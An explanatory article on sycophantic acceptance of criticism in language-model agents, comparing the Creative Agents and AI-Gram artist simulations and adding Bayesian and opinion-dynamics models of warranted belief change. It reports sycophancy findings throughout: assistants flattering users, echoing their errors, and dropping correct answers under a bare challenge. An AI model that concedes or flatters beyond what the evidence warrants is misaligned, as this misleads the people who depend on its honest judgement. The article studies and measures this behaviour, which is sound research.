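# Sycophantic acceptance of feedback in language-model agents: why agents told to be easily persuaded drift toward the critic's views

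## What it means for an agent to accept feedback sycophantically

Sycophantic acceptance of feedback is a language-model agent's habit of conceding more to criticism of its work or opinions than the criticism deserves. The agents here play artists, authors or reviewers. They carry the comments they receive into whatever they produce next, so a small concession can grow over many rounds.

Imasato, Miyazawa and colleagues (2025) simulated a small art world in *Creative Agents*, with a novice painter and a mentor who likes green. In one run, the mentor found the novice's first painting, which used the fashionable blue, too safe, and included greens in a list of suggestions. Two paintings later, the mentor suggested green more explicitly. The novice decided to try colours other than blue, and by the sixth painting was using green alongside red and blue. The mentor complimented the red and the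 green.

### Models, roles and loops

The painter and the mentor both ran on large language models. A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text one fragment at a time by computing which fragment is likely to come next. It learned those likelihoods from an enormous body of writing. The model retains nothing of an exchange between calls, so whatever an agent "remembers" is text that the surrounding program pastes back into the prompt.

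A prompt can include a role description, or persona, that tells the model whom to play. In the first version of *Creative Agents* (Imasato, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2024), the model answers as a young boy who "has no artistic talent" but wants to learn. When the mentor's description replaces the boy's, the same model writes criticism.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a role, a memory and a task, and its outputs feed its later inputs. In each round of the art simulation, the program combines a description of the art world with the artist's role description and asks the model what the artist has just painted. An image generator turns the answer into a picture, and the mentor agent comments on both the picture and the description. The program then gives these comments to the artist agent and asks "How do you react to this feedback?" and what it will do next. The reply is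 a self-description, a text that an agent writes about itself after feedback. The program condenses this and earlier self-descriptions into a summary and adds it to the artist's prompt, so the prompt for the next painting already includes the artist's promise to change. Drift is the change in an agent's views, work or self-description over repeated rounds of this kind.

The question at the end of the loop is also slanted, because it calls for a reaction and a plan but not a judgment about whether the mentor is right.

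In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model to predict which response people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with that predictor. If people tend to reward agreement, this could make the model more ready to agree, though researchers dispute how much of that readiness comes from this training.

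### Three explanations of one green painting

At least three different things could have put the green on the canvas.

- *Instructed deference*: the agent yields because its role description asks for yielding or implies it.
- *Sycophancy*: the agent yields beyond what the critic's reasons or reliability justify, because training has left the model too ready to agree.
- *Warranted updating*: the agent changes its view by as much as the evidence in the feedback justifies.

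There is a good case for instructed deference here, because the designers wanted it. Imasato and colleagues made their artists unskilled so that they would be "more susceptible" to advice and changes would be easier to see. An agent playing a beginner would play the role badly if it argued with the mentor over every colour. It is debatable whether obedience to a role counts as sycophancy.

The case for sycophancy would be stronger if an agent with a more confident role gave way just as readily. Something like that happens in a worked example from the 2024 version, where Imasato and colleagues cast the artist as a professional who must live by selling art. The critic dismissed one painting after another, and after the fifth verdict the artist began its self-description by calling itself "grateful for the mentor's discerning observation". The artist never disputed anything, even in the first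 round, when the critic asked "Where is the solitary figure?" The artist's own description of that painting had included one, but the image generator had left it out. However, this is a single run, and the study's standard template for the reflection step calls the two parties an art student and an art teacher, so the template may have put the artist back in the role of a pupil.

An artist who follows the mentor's feedback may be responding to good evidence, which is easy to overlook. The mentor is also the judge. Its favourable comments earn a painting points, and points decide which works count as significant. The artist's role description includes a wish to succeed, so learning that the mentor likes green is both true and useful information, and a human student with such an examiner might well use green without being servile. The mentor's remarks are decent evidence that green will please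 the mentor, but much weaker evidence that green makes a better painting. An artist who comes to believe the latter on the mentor's word has moved too far, even though it would paint the same picture with either belief.

So the output alone does not show whether an agent accepted feedback sycophantically, as the existing definitions confirm. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift damages "epistemic integrity", meaning the response's grounding in truth, evidence and proper correction. Anyone can check the first two against a transcript, but judging the damage requires knowing what the evidence was worth, because a shift in response to better evidence does no damage. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, similarly warns that the sentence an experimenter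 adds to provoke sycophancy may carry valid evidence, which would make the changed answer rational.

Whether the new answer turns out to be right doesn't settle whether the agent changed its answer sycophantically. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one must judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a bare assertion is sometimes true. They gave models factual questions along with claims favouring a particular answer, and varied who made the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claimed answer 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 21% and 27%. In half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim gave the right answer. Opus 5's low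 rate of agreement with the user therefore looks like independence, but it also rejected many correct answers, which makes it look rather stubborn.

A count of how often an agent accepts feedback has the same weakness. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one thing and keep everything else the same, for instance by removing the novice from the role description or the reasons from the critique.

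### The relatives of accepted criticism

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for personal gain. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and finds that AI researchers largely define sycophancy by behaviour rather than motive, which nobody can observe directly in a model. The paper sorts this behaviour by whether it concerns the user's positions or the user as a person, and by whether it is open or implicit.

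Flattery is the kind of sycophancy closest to the dictionary definition. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Sharma and colleagues called this "feedback sycophancy". The name can be confusing because the model in their study gives the feedback, whereas an agent that accepts criticism too readily receives it.

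Another form of sycophancy is echoing the user. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the assistants became less accurate, by up to 27% in the case of Meta's LLaMA 2. They also repeated users' mistakes. When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 discussed it as Plath's, although it could name the real poet. A model can also adopt a user's general outlook without agreeing to any particular claim, which *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) treats separately as "perspective sycophancy".

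A closely related behavior is abandoning a correct answer when challenged. Sharma and colleagues let an assistant answer a question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The challenge contains no argument, so giving in to it is hard to justify. But a critic of a painting or a manuscript usually offers some reasons, good or bad, and there is often no correct answer to check the result against. When an agent in a loop gives in, it also writes the concession into its own prompt, where it continues to affect later work.

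Results about one kind of sycophancy cannot safely be applied to another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with false claims from praise of the user and argues that the two are not a single behaviour inside the model. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark built on rebuttals of factual answers, but the least sycophantic on one built on personal advice. The terminology is also unsettled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that two researchers replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same preprint.

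Sycophantic acceptance of criticism does not fit neatly into the cases that researchers have studied most. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) lists "stance instability under pressure" and "unwarranted deference" among the forms of inappropriate agreement, and a novice who gives in to a mentor could show both. But of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open surrender on checkable claims. Only one dealt with implicit deference to a person's competence or status, which fits a grateful pupil's behavior fairly well.

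### Why it passes for a virtue

Sycophantic acceptance of criticism is harder to detect than flattery. A second reader can see that a poem doesn't merit the praise it received. When an author accepts criticism, the poem may improve, and the author sounds modest and teachable. People admire this openness, and teachers and editors depend on it. An apology for an imaginary mistake reads exactly like an apology for a real one, so a reader must first work out whether the critic was right to tell them apart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a grading system that labels each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and combines that label with the model's response. In their scheme, a model can also fail by strongly challenging a valid claim. An agent that dismisses sound feedback should likewise be counted as making a mistake.

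The overlap between openness and deference can be measured. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) draws on the social psychology concept of conversational receptiveness, which is language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, whether or not one ends up sharing it. In the paper's example, a user likes a poem that the model would judge to be poor. A receptive reply acknowledges why someone might like the poem. It is independent if it then names the poem's flaws, and sycophantic if it calls the poem excellent.

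Researchers took comments from an online forum in which people had told a poster that the poster was in the wrong, and had a model rewrite them in a more receptive style. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but they scored clearly higher on existing measures of social sycophancy, which are based on validation, indirectness and a positive tone. Searching an agent's self-descriptions for thanks and humility would likewise mislabel merely polite agents as sycophantic.

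Isley and colleagues found that instructions about a model's manner can also change its judgement. They measured whether a model's verdict shifted in the user's favour when the user told the story, compared with a neutral account of the same events. A score of 0.5 means that the teller made no difference. An instruction to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and then revised its tone, the scores stayed near their starting points, at 0.48 and 0.50. These shifts are modest, and they come from moral advice, where the model gives criticism instead of receiving it. Still, they give some reason to suspect that a role description that asks only for an open mind will also make an agent somewhat more deferential.

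### Where the difference matters

Simulated artists, as in *Creative Agents* and *Artism* (2025), are the most literal case. In *Artism*, artist agents observe one another's works and statements, reflect, plan and act, and visitors can watch their views clash on a simulated social network. A survey of the field, *Creativity in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), treats the choice of persona as one influence on what such agents produce. If an artist changes style because its role description made it easy to persuade, the designer has learned something about the role description. The change can count as evidence about how criticism affects creative work only if the designer has ruled out that explanation.

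Sycophancy matters more when agents stand in for real people. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends using language models to produce data that researchers can treat like data from human subjects, and it names sycophancy as one of five obstacles. It cites a finding that GPT-4 tends to be more trusting than people are and, unlike people, obeys simple instructions such as "you need to trust the other player". In simulated peer review, an author agent that concedes every objection will make review look more persuasive than it is, and a reviewer agent that raises its score after any confident rebuttal will make rebuttals look too effective. Deference can be realistic in such a simulation, since real novices also defer to their teachers. An agent errs when it defers more than the people it represents would, or for reasons they would not have.

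An agent that revises real work such as a program, report or translation after a critique isn't playing a character, and nobody wants it to imitate a beginner's humility. It should change a passage only if the critic has given grounds for the change. If the critic is mistaken and the agent complies, sound work gets worse, and someone who later reads the log sees only a polite acknowledgement and a prompt revision.

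## Two simulations of artists with opposite results

Two simulations of artists played by language models seem to give opposite results about feedback. In the simulation by Imasato and colleagues, novices changed their paintings, and what they wrote about themselves, after a mentor criticised their work. In *AI-Gram*, Shin (2026) followed about a thousand artist agents on a social network where only agents can post, and found that they kept their own styles. Agents that received more hostile comments changed slightly less than the rest.

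In both simulations, the agents behaved roughly as their role descriptions would suggest, so the results conflict less than they appear to. For the same reason, neither simulation is good evidence of how readily the underlying models agree when they haven't been assigned the role of a beginner or an artist with a signature style.

### A theory of creativity turned into a program

Imasato and colleagues built their simulation on the systems model of creativity, a theory by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. It describes creativity as the product of a system rather than of a person or a painting alone. Individuals produce new works, a "field" of experts and institutions selects the ones worth keeping, and a "domain", the culture's store of accepted works and conventions, passes them on to the next individuals. Work that the field rejects never enters the culture, so by this theory it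 isn't creative, however original its maker thinks it is. An artist who listens to critics fits the theory, which may be why the study does not examine ready acceptance as a possible fault.

The two versions of the study are best read as separate experiments. The first, which Imasato and colleagues posted on 26 November 2024, ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was set in an imaginary school and relied mainly on human raters. The second, published in *IEEE Access* in September 2025, ran on Gemini Flash 1.5 and 2.0 and replaced the raters with colour counts and computed scores. Imasato and colleagues also made a firmer claim in the second version, concluding that agents with feedback can make more novel and more valuable work, after writing in 2024 only that agents "may perform better" within the systems model.

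Both simulations use much the same loop of painting, comment and reflection. The program keeps a ranked list of paintings, which starts with famous real ones, and prompts a model for three keywords on each of the top three. These nine keywords go into the description of the art world that the artist reads before painting. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates the images. In the 2024 version, the mentor is prompted to say whether the student conveyed his intentions, whether the painting is creative, and why.

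A small classifier labels each of the mentor's comments as positive or not, and a painting gets a point for each positive comment. The mentor also reconsiders every older painting in each round, and the program halves the accumulated points at intervals so that fashions can fade. The mentor therefore influences the artist both through its comments and through the keywords of the paintings it has favoured.

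After each reflection, a second, smaller model writes the summary that is added to the artist's role description. In 2024, in five of 120 rounds with feedback, the artist kept writing about its own intentions instead of describing a painting, because the reflections had carried over into the next task.

### How the artists became easy to teach

In the 2024 version, one artist is a boy who has no talent and "knows very little about art". The other is an equally untalented young person who dreams of being "creative and successful". The 2025 artists are also novices who want to succeed in the art industry but lack the skill. Imasato and colleagues expected this to make them more willing to adopt trends.

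Imasato and colleagues wanted this susceptibility because it made changes easier to see, and they chose the critic for the same reason. While trying out roles for the 2025 version, they found that agents cast as mentors or teachers gave more instructional feedback than agents cast as critics or curators. Concrete instructions made it clearer when a comment had led an artist to change course. They also made the comments easier to obey, though the paper doesn't discuss this effect.

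No role description printed in the 2024 version includes an explicit instruction to be easily persuaded, and Imasato and colleagues do not mention sycophancy. The artist's lack of talent and wish to improve only imply that the artist should be easily persuaded, but that is enough for the deference to count as instructed.

An appendix to the 2024 version comes closer to an open instruction. It describes one artist who lacks confidence and really enjoys hearing feedback from other people, and another who has "a lot of pride and passion" for what they create and is inspired by Picasso and van Gogh. The appendix shows only the first image by each artist, painted before any feedback, so it doesn't show how the proud artist responded to criticism.

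### What a hundred raters preferred

The 2024 experiment consisted of four simulations with feedback and four without. Each simulation had two artists, who made fifteen paintings each. The artists with feedback wrote slightly more varied descriptions, with an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for those without, on a scale from 0 to 1. One isolated artist kept nearly the same theme in 14 of 15 rounds, usually with a dragon as the main subject.

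In their main test, a survey, Imasato and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of images with short captions and asked which image in each pair was more creative. In pairs that compared an artist given feedback with an isolated artist at the same round, the artists given feedback won by 424 votes to 376.

That is a small lead. If the raters had tossed a coin for each of the 800 votes, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in ten. Of the 48-vote lead, 44 votes came from the tenth paintings, where the artists with feedback won 122 to 78. By the fifteenth and last painting the isolated artists were ahead, 105 to 95, which is not what steady improvement under a mentor should produce.

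The lead disappeared among raters who used the captions. Stable Diffusion often left details out of the picture, occasionally the main subject, so the captions are a more faithful record of the language model's ideas. Imasato and colleagues therefore counted again with only the 40 raters who said that the captions had influenced them at least moderately. In this group, the artists with feedback lost by 149 votes to 171. This gap could also easily be chance, but if feedback had clearly improved the agents' ideas, these raters should have noticed.

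The survey also paired paintings from different rounds by the same artist to test whether artists improved over time. The tenth and fifteenth paintings won 680 of 1,200 votes against the first and fifth for artists with feedback, and 672 of 1,200 for isolated artists. The preference for later paintings was almost as strong for the isolated artists, who worked from the same prompt throughout and had nothing to learn from, so feedback can't explain much of it. Caption readers preferred later work somewhat more strongly when the artists had feedback, but the difference from isolated artists was not statistically significant (p = 0.1).

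Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret. The isolated artists in the 2024 simulation lacked the mentor's comments, the reflection step and fresh keywords from the ranking, and any of these three differences could have caused it.

### Blue, red and green

The 2025 version repairs part of this, because its isolated artists also reflect after each painting, with the critique left out of the prompt. It also gives the artists something definite to get right. The description of the art world names one colour that makes a painting highly creative, and the mentor may have a private favourite. Imasato and colleagues ran six simulations in each of four settings:

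- the art world prizes blue throughout
- the art world prizes blue, and the mentor likes green
- the art world prizes blue until the fifth painting, when red replaces it
- red replaces blue in the same way, and the mentor likes green

Every simulation had a mentor, one artist who received the mentor's comments and one who did not.

Both kinds of artist mentioned blue in every description where blue counted. The artists with feedback mentioned red and green in about half of the descriptions where those colours counted, while the isolated artists hardly ever did. The images showed a similar pattern, with some exceptions. The isolated artists used significantly more blue than the artists with feedback, and they did not use significantly less red in the setting where red replaced blue and the mentor had no favourite.

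The result for green was almost guaranteed, because the taste for green appeared only in the mentor's role description and an isolated artist could satisfy it only by luck. For red, however, the study says that the isolated artists also read the description of the art world. If their copy included the new text, they had the same news about red as everyone else and mostly failed to act on it. The mentor's comments may have helped by repeating that news in a form that called for a response. If so, an artist who responded to them was updating on good information.

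The novelty scores fit this reading. Imasato and colleagues computed them with a method that rates a work as creative when it differs from earlier works and resembles later ones. Artists with feedback scored higher overall (p = 0.01). Their advantage was significant at the sixth and seventh paintings, just after the favoured colour changed in half of the simulations. At the ninth painting the isolated artists scored significantly higher, mainly because of the setting in which blue stayed in favour and the mentor had no taste of its own. Feedback seems to have helped mostly when there was a change to report. But the ten rounds were tested separately, so a result at any single round deserves limited weight.

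The measurement closest to drift is how much the artists' self-descriptions changed between rounds. Imasato and colleagues converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between embeddings from consecutive rounds, which they interpret as a shift in perspective. The distances were larger for artists with feedback in all four settings, but the difference was significant only in the two where red replaced blue (p = 0.04 without the mentor's taste for green and 0.007 with it).

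This measure shows how much an artist's text changed between rounds, but not whether the artist moved toward the mentor or away. An artist with feedback also reads a new critique each round, while the isolated artist reflects on much the same material as before, so we would expect more variation in the replies with feedback even from an agent that argues with every comment. Showing drift toward the critic would require measuring the distance between the artist's text and the critic's and finding that it shrinks.

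### Seven paintings under one mentor

An appendix to the 2025 version describes one artist's seven paintings in the setting where red replaces blue and the mentor likes green. This is the run mentioned earlier, in which the artist eventually used green. The change looks less like a smooth conversion to the mentor's taste when followed round by round.

In replying to the first critique, the artist adopted the mentor's suggestions of texture, contrast and a touch of subtle violence, but did not address green. The mentor was very positive about the second painting but found it somewhat shallow. The mentor felt that the third still lacked something to make it stand out, and hinted more plainly about green. The artist decided to try other colours only after this comment.

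The artist then dropped blue altogether. Commenting on the fourth painting, the mentor pointed out the missing blue, which at that point still made a painting highly creative. The mentor had suggested adding a colour, but the artist abandoned the one colour that everybody already liked. This is probably better evidence of excessive acceptance than the green that came later, since nothing in the feedback supported dropping blue.

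Before the fifth painting, the experimenters switched the favoured colour to red. The artist's self-description still favoured colours other than blue, and Imasato and colleagues note that this leftover resolution now helped the artist. Some of the artist's apparently quick adaptation to the new fashion in this run was therefore the accidental result of an earlier concession.

The mentor approved of the fifth painting's colours but again felt that it lacked something to make it stand out. It mostly praised the sixth, the one with green in it, and complained that the seventh was predictable. The mentor found something lacking in nearly every round, even in work it liked, and the artist kept revising its plans in response. When a critic always has another reservation and an artist always accepts it, the work can change a great deal for weak reasons.

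The summariser slowed the drift because it produced nearly the same passage in most rounds, even though the artist's replies dealt with quite different criticisms. It also sometimes cut a sentence short. Imasato and colleagues concede that this memory did not work as expected. An artist could therefore promise a great deal in its reply and carry little of it into the next painting.

### A professional who agrees and repeats himself

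In the 2024 version's worked example, a professional artist faces a critic who is looking for the next big revelation in art. The artist wants to make "the ultimate creative artwork", and neither this goal nor the word "professional" implies modesty.

The artist thanked or praised the critic in all five rounds. It said that it appreciated the first critique, that the second had lit a fire within it, and that the third had illuminated a path to excellence. In its fourth reply it said it was inspired by its mentor's guidance, and in its fifth it expressed gratitude. The critic remained unimpressed, dismissing the third painting as "seen it before" and the fifth as "been there, seen that".

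In four of its five replies, the artist promised to use unconventional materials, as the critic had advised from the start, but its paintings did not reflect these promises. The first description has a solitary figure in a city of skyscrapers. The second and third are mostly abstract declarations. The fourth and fifth return to a solitary figure in a city, who in the fifth is a young woman in a hooded sweatshirt.

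The likely source is the list of keywords, which began with "urban solitude" and later included "urban alienation" and "solitary". These keywords kept prompting the artist to paint lonely people in cities, while the critic kept complaining that everyone had already painted them. The agent agreed with the critic in its replies but still followed the keywords in its paintings. Imasato and colleagues suggest another, compatible reason for the lack of originality, which is that they had described the agents and the art world in very generic terms.

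The student-and-teacher wording of the reflection step also seems to have affected the replies, which use the word "mentor" even though the other agent's role description uses "art critic". Giving an agent a confident role is a weak test of confidence if the rest of the prompt contradicts that role.

### When acceptance counts as success

Imasato and colleagues tested whether feedback makes artist agents more creative, and they can't fairly be faulted for not studying sycophancy. But their design can't show that language models readily accept criticism, though readers may draw that conclusion from the results.

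No reported run gave feedback to a resistant artist. Every artist in the main experiments was an unskilled beginner who wanted to succeed, so the results can't show how much of the change depended on those traits. The slanted question in the reflection step also pushes the artists toward accepting feedback.

The scoring is a more serious problem. The 2025 version defines a painting's value by its use of the target colours, and the mentor's favourite, green, is one of them. An artist who adopts green because the mentor likes it would therefore score higher than one who considered the same advice and kept to blue and grey for good reasons. This means a higher score is not evidence that accepting the advice was wise.

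Imasato and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They grant that artists can also be creative by defying norms, and that merely following trends should not count as creative in a more realistic setting. But they argue that a real artist who wants success and lacks expertise, like their simulated artists, is very unlikely to make a breakthrough by defying trends. A novice's best chance, in their view, is to make what people already consider creative. They add that trends can also inspire artists.

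This is a reasonable defence of the simulated novice. On this account, deference is part of the role and fairly sensible for someone with the novice's goals and ignorance. The defence works less well for the mentor's fondness for green, which is one examiner's taste and not a trend. Accepting it also means accepting the main point, that the artists' behaviour follows largely from the roles they were given.

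### A network of artists who keep their style

Shin gave agents a very different kind of role on AI-Gram, a live social platform where 1,007 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, post images and respond to one another. People can look and leave likes but can't post or comment. At the time of writing, the agents had produced 6,255 posts, 8,286 comments and 4,684 image replies.

Each agent has a role description of 100 to 300 words covering its artistic identity, visual style, favourite subjects and way of commenting. One agent photographs food, and others work in manga or stained glass. The program puts this description at the top of every prompt, followed by the agent's own recent posts, recent posts by accounts it follows, a few random posts, and any comments, likes or follows it has received. The model then chooses one action: post, comment, reply with an image, like, follow or wait.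 If it chooses to make an image, it writes a prompt for the image generator Flux. After each action, the agent pauses for 10 to 45 minutes. It has no long-term memory of what others said to it, and no step requires it to respond to criticism.

To see whether agents picked up their neighbours' styles, Shin used CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers in such a way that similar images get similar lists. The average over an agent's posts in a three-day window stands for its style in that window. The contagion index for agent *a* in window *t* is then

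contagion(*a*, *t*) = cos(*own style* in *t* + 1, *neighbours' style* in *t*) − cos(*own style* in *t* + 1, *random agents' style* in *t*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. Neighbours are the agents that *a* has interacted with, weighted by how much they interacted. A positive index means the agent ends up closer to its neighbours than to agents picked at random.

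The average over 457 observations was 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0028 to 0.0048), so there was no detectable pull in either direction. A check with a measure better suited to texture gave 0.010, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

The index is crude, however, because it records where an agent stands after the exposure without subtracting where it stood before. Agents on the platform already tended to interact with others whose images resembled theirs, and Shin points out that this should push the index above zero even if no agent ever changed. Shin therefore calls the near-zero result conservative. The result could also be seen as puzzling, because the index did not detect a resemblance that another measure in the same study had found.

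The agents also replied to one another's images, spontaneously forming chains up to 60 images long. In one chain about a lion, each agent painted the lion in its own style. Neighbouring images in a chain had an average similarity of 0.702, compared with 0.626 for randomly paired images. The agents took up one another's subjects but kept their own styles, a combination Shin calls "aesthetic sovereignty".

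### Hostile comments and slightly steadier styles

The contagion index measures imitation. To study criticism, Shin checked whether agents that received more hostile comments changed their style more from one window to the next. They changed slightly less. The correlation between hostile exposure and style change was −0.084 in one version of the paper and −0.087 in another. The latter also gives the number of observations (522), the p-value (0.047), and the average style change, which was 0.477 for agents with much hostile exposure and 0.521 for those with little.

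Shin named this "visual identity reactance", after the psychological theory that people hold on more firmly to what they feel pressured to give up. Shin proposed that a hostile comment later in the prompt reinforces the role description at the top, so the agent follows its assigned style more closely. In one chain, two agents attacked the carrots in a food photographer's post, and the photographer's later posts became more specifically about food.

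The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of −0.084 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in style change. An appendix lists only 76 hostile comments, and 51 of them came from four agents whose roles made them hostile. Shin calls the direction of the effect opposite to the hypothesis, but the preregistered hypothesis predicted a negative correlation. It is therefore unclear what the test was supposed to confirm.

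The study is also observational, and Shin lists activity, visibility and participation in chains as factors that might explain the result. Activity could explain it without reactance. Agents that post often will tend to attract more comments of every kind, including hostile ones. Their average style in a window is also based on more images, so it varies less by chance. Busy agents would then appear both more criticised and more steadfast, even if comments had no effect on any agent.

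It is also debatable whether the comments gave the agents anything to accept. One agent told another, "Every element you add weakens the image. You've added twelve." That gives some reason for the criticism, but the speaker is a character devoted to minimalism who says such things to everyone. In another comment, an agent called the motion blur in a photograph predictable and suggested capturing stillness instead, which a mentor might well have said. Shin's list of 20 words that mark hostile comments includes "safe" and "predictable", which are close to the mentor's complaints about the first and seventh paintings in *Creative Agents*. What the critics said in the two studies was more similar than the labels "mentor" and "hostile" suggest, and the studies differ more in what the agents had to do in response.

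### Comparing the two designs

| | Imasato and colleagues | Shin |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Unskilled novice who wants to succeed | 100–300 words that fix an identity, a visual style and favourite subjects |
| Kind of critic | One mentor whose verdicts also rank the paintings | Other agents on the network, four of them hostile by design |
| Content of critique | A comment on every painting, usually with suggestions | Scattered remarks, often dismissive, sometimes with a suggestion |
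| Memory | Summary of all earlier replies to feedback, added to the role | Recent posts and interactions, with nothing kept across sessions |
| Reflection step | After every painting the artist states its reaction and next actions | None; the agent can ignore a comment |
| Measurements | 2024: raters' votes and variety. 2025: target colours, novelty, change in self-description | Closeness to neighbours' image style; style change against hostile exposure |

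Almost any row of this table could explain the opposite results, but the role is the most obvious candidate. Imasato and colleagues' artists had no style to defend, while those in Shin's *AI-Gram* had one spelled out at the top of every prompt. An agent told that it paints in the manner of manga is following instructions when it ignores a critic, just as the novice is when it defers to the mentor. If the role explains the difference, a trained readiness to agree could be present in both sets of models without showing up in either result.

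The reflection step makes the novice write down a reaction to each comment, and the memory gives it a summary of those reactions before it paints again. On AI-Gram, a comment is one item in a crowded prompt and soon drops out of it. Shin expects that agents with longer memories might hold on to their styles less firmly. The critic's position probably matters too, since an agent has much more reason to listen to a mentor who awards the points than to repaint its work for a stranger who insults everybody.

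Shin argues that social influence on AI-Gram can change the subject of an image without reaching its style, because the language model writes a text prompt and a separate model draws the image. This separation may weaken the influence of feedback on style, but it can't by itself explain why one group of artists changed and the other did not. A prompt can specify watercolour or harsh light as easily as green, and in *Creative Agents*, which also uses a separate image model, the mentor's colours did appear in the images.

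The studies also used different models, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in the other, and all of them are several generations old by late 2026. Neither study varied one of these features while holding the others constant, so no one has yet isolated any of the explanations. Shin acknowledges that the proposed mechanisms rest on observation, not on experiments that remove each one in turn. The agents in *Artism* would fall between the two designs, since they have the established identities of known artists but also a reflection step in which they update their artistic views. *Artism* reports that these agents sometimes contradicted the artists' documented positions, but it gives no measurement of how far criticism changed the agents' views.

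The two studies may also agree more than they appear to, because they measured change differently. A touch of green in one painting counts as a change in *Creative Agents* but would barely affect an average over several images on AI-Gram. Shin also did not measure what agents wrote back to their critics. Some may have thanked them warmly and kept painting as before, much as the professional artist did in the 2024 example.

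## What a warranted change of mind would look like

To say that an agent sycophantically conceded too much, we need a standard for how much the criticism warranted. Probability theory provides one. Models of social influence, first developed for groups of people, show how an agent can depart from that standard a little in each round and end up far from it.

### What one remark is worth

Suppose an artist gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim "green would improve this painting", and a mentor then says that it would. Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

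new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose this mentor recommends green 80% of the time when it would help and 40% of the time when it wouldn't. The ratio is then 2, so the artist's odds rise from 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The remark justifies a substantial change, but the artist should still think green probably wouldn't help.

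The ratio depends on the mentor's reliability. A mentor who loves green might recommend it 95% of the time when it would help and 90% of the time when it wouldn't. The ratio is then about 1.06, so the same words should move the artist only to 0.31. The mentor in *Creative Agents* had a taste for green and was presumably closer to this second kind. An artist who couldn't have known about that taste could reasonably have given the remark more weight.

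Suppose the mentor makes the same remark twice more. Someone who has recommended green once will probably recommend it again whether or not green would help, so each repetition has a ratio close to 1. Even if each had a ratio of 1.05, the two together would raise the artist's probability only to 0.49. But an artist who treats the three remarks as if they came from three mentors who had looked at the painting separately doubles the odds three times and reaches 0.77. This artist now thinks that green would probably help, despite having learned almost nothing since the first remark. A repetition should count for more only if it adds something new, for instance that green would separate the figure from the background.

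In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, this bias makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. People often make this mistake too. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019), many participants counted related pieces of information twice.

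Language-model agents face a version of this problem even when the critic doesn't repeat anything, because the model reads about the same criticism again each round in the prompt's running summary. The prompt may not label it as old evidence.

### Moving part of the way, again and again

A simpler model of influence leaves evidence out altogether. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace it to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure a person's power over a group, and to DeGroot, who wanted a procedure for combining experts' probabilities. In each round, an agent takes a weighted average of its own view and the views of those it listens to. With a single critic, this becomes

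next view = (1 − *w*) × own view + *w* × critic's view

where *w* is between 0 and 1. If the critic never moves, each round leaves a fraction 1 − *w* of the gap, and *n* rounds leave (1 − *w*)ⁿ of it. For any fixed *w* above zero this fraction shrinks towards nothing, so the agent always ends at the critic's view, and *w* sets only the speed. With *w* = 0.5, the agent closes nine-tenths of the gap within four rounds. With *w* = 0.1 it needs 22.

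Listening to a second critic doesn't protect the agent's own opinion either. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the example of an agent that gives equal weight to its own opinion and those of two people who never change their minds. Its opinion ends up exactly halfway between theirs, wherever it started.

Friedkin and Johnsen added an anchor to this model, which keeps part of the agent's first view in every round:

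next view = *s* × [(1 − *w*) × own view + *w* × critic's view] + (1 − *s*) × first view

*s* is the agent's susceptibility. At *s* = 1 the anchor disappears and the formula is the plain average again, while at *s* = 0 the agent keeps its first view. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the anchor as an innate opinion that stays fixed and private while the agent's expressed opinion moves. Researchers have tested the model on small and medium-sized groups of people, and according to Proskurnikov and Tempo, the results supported it.

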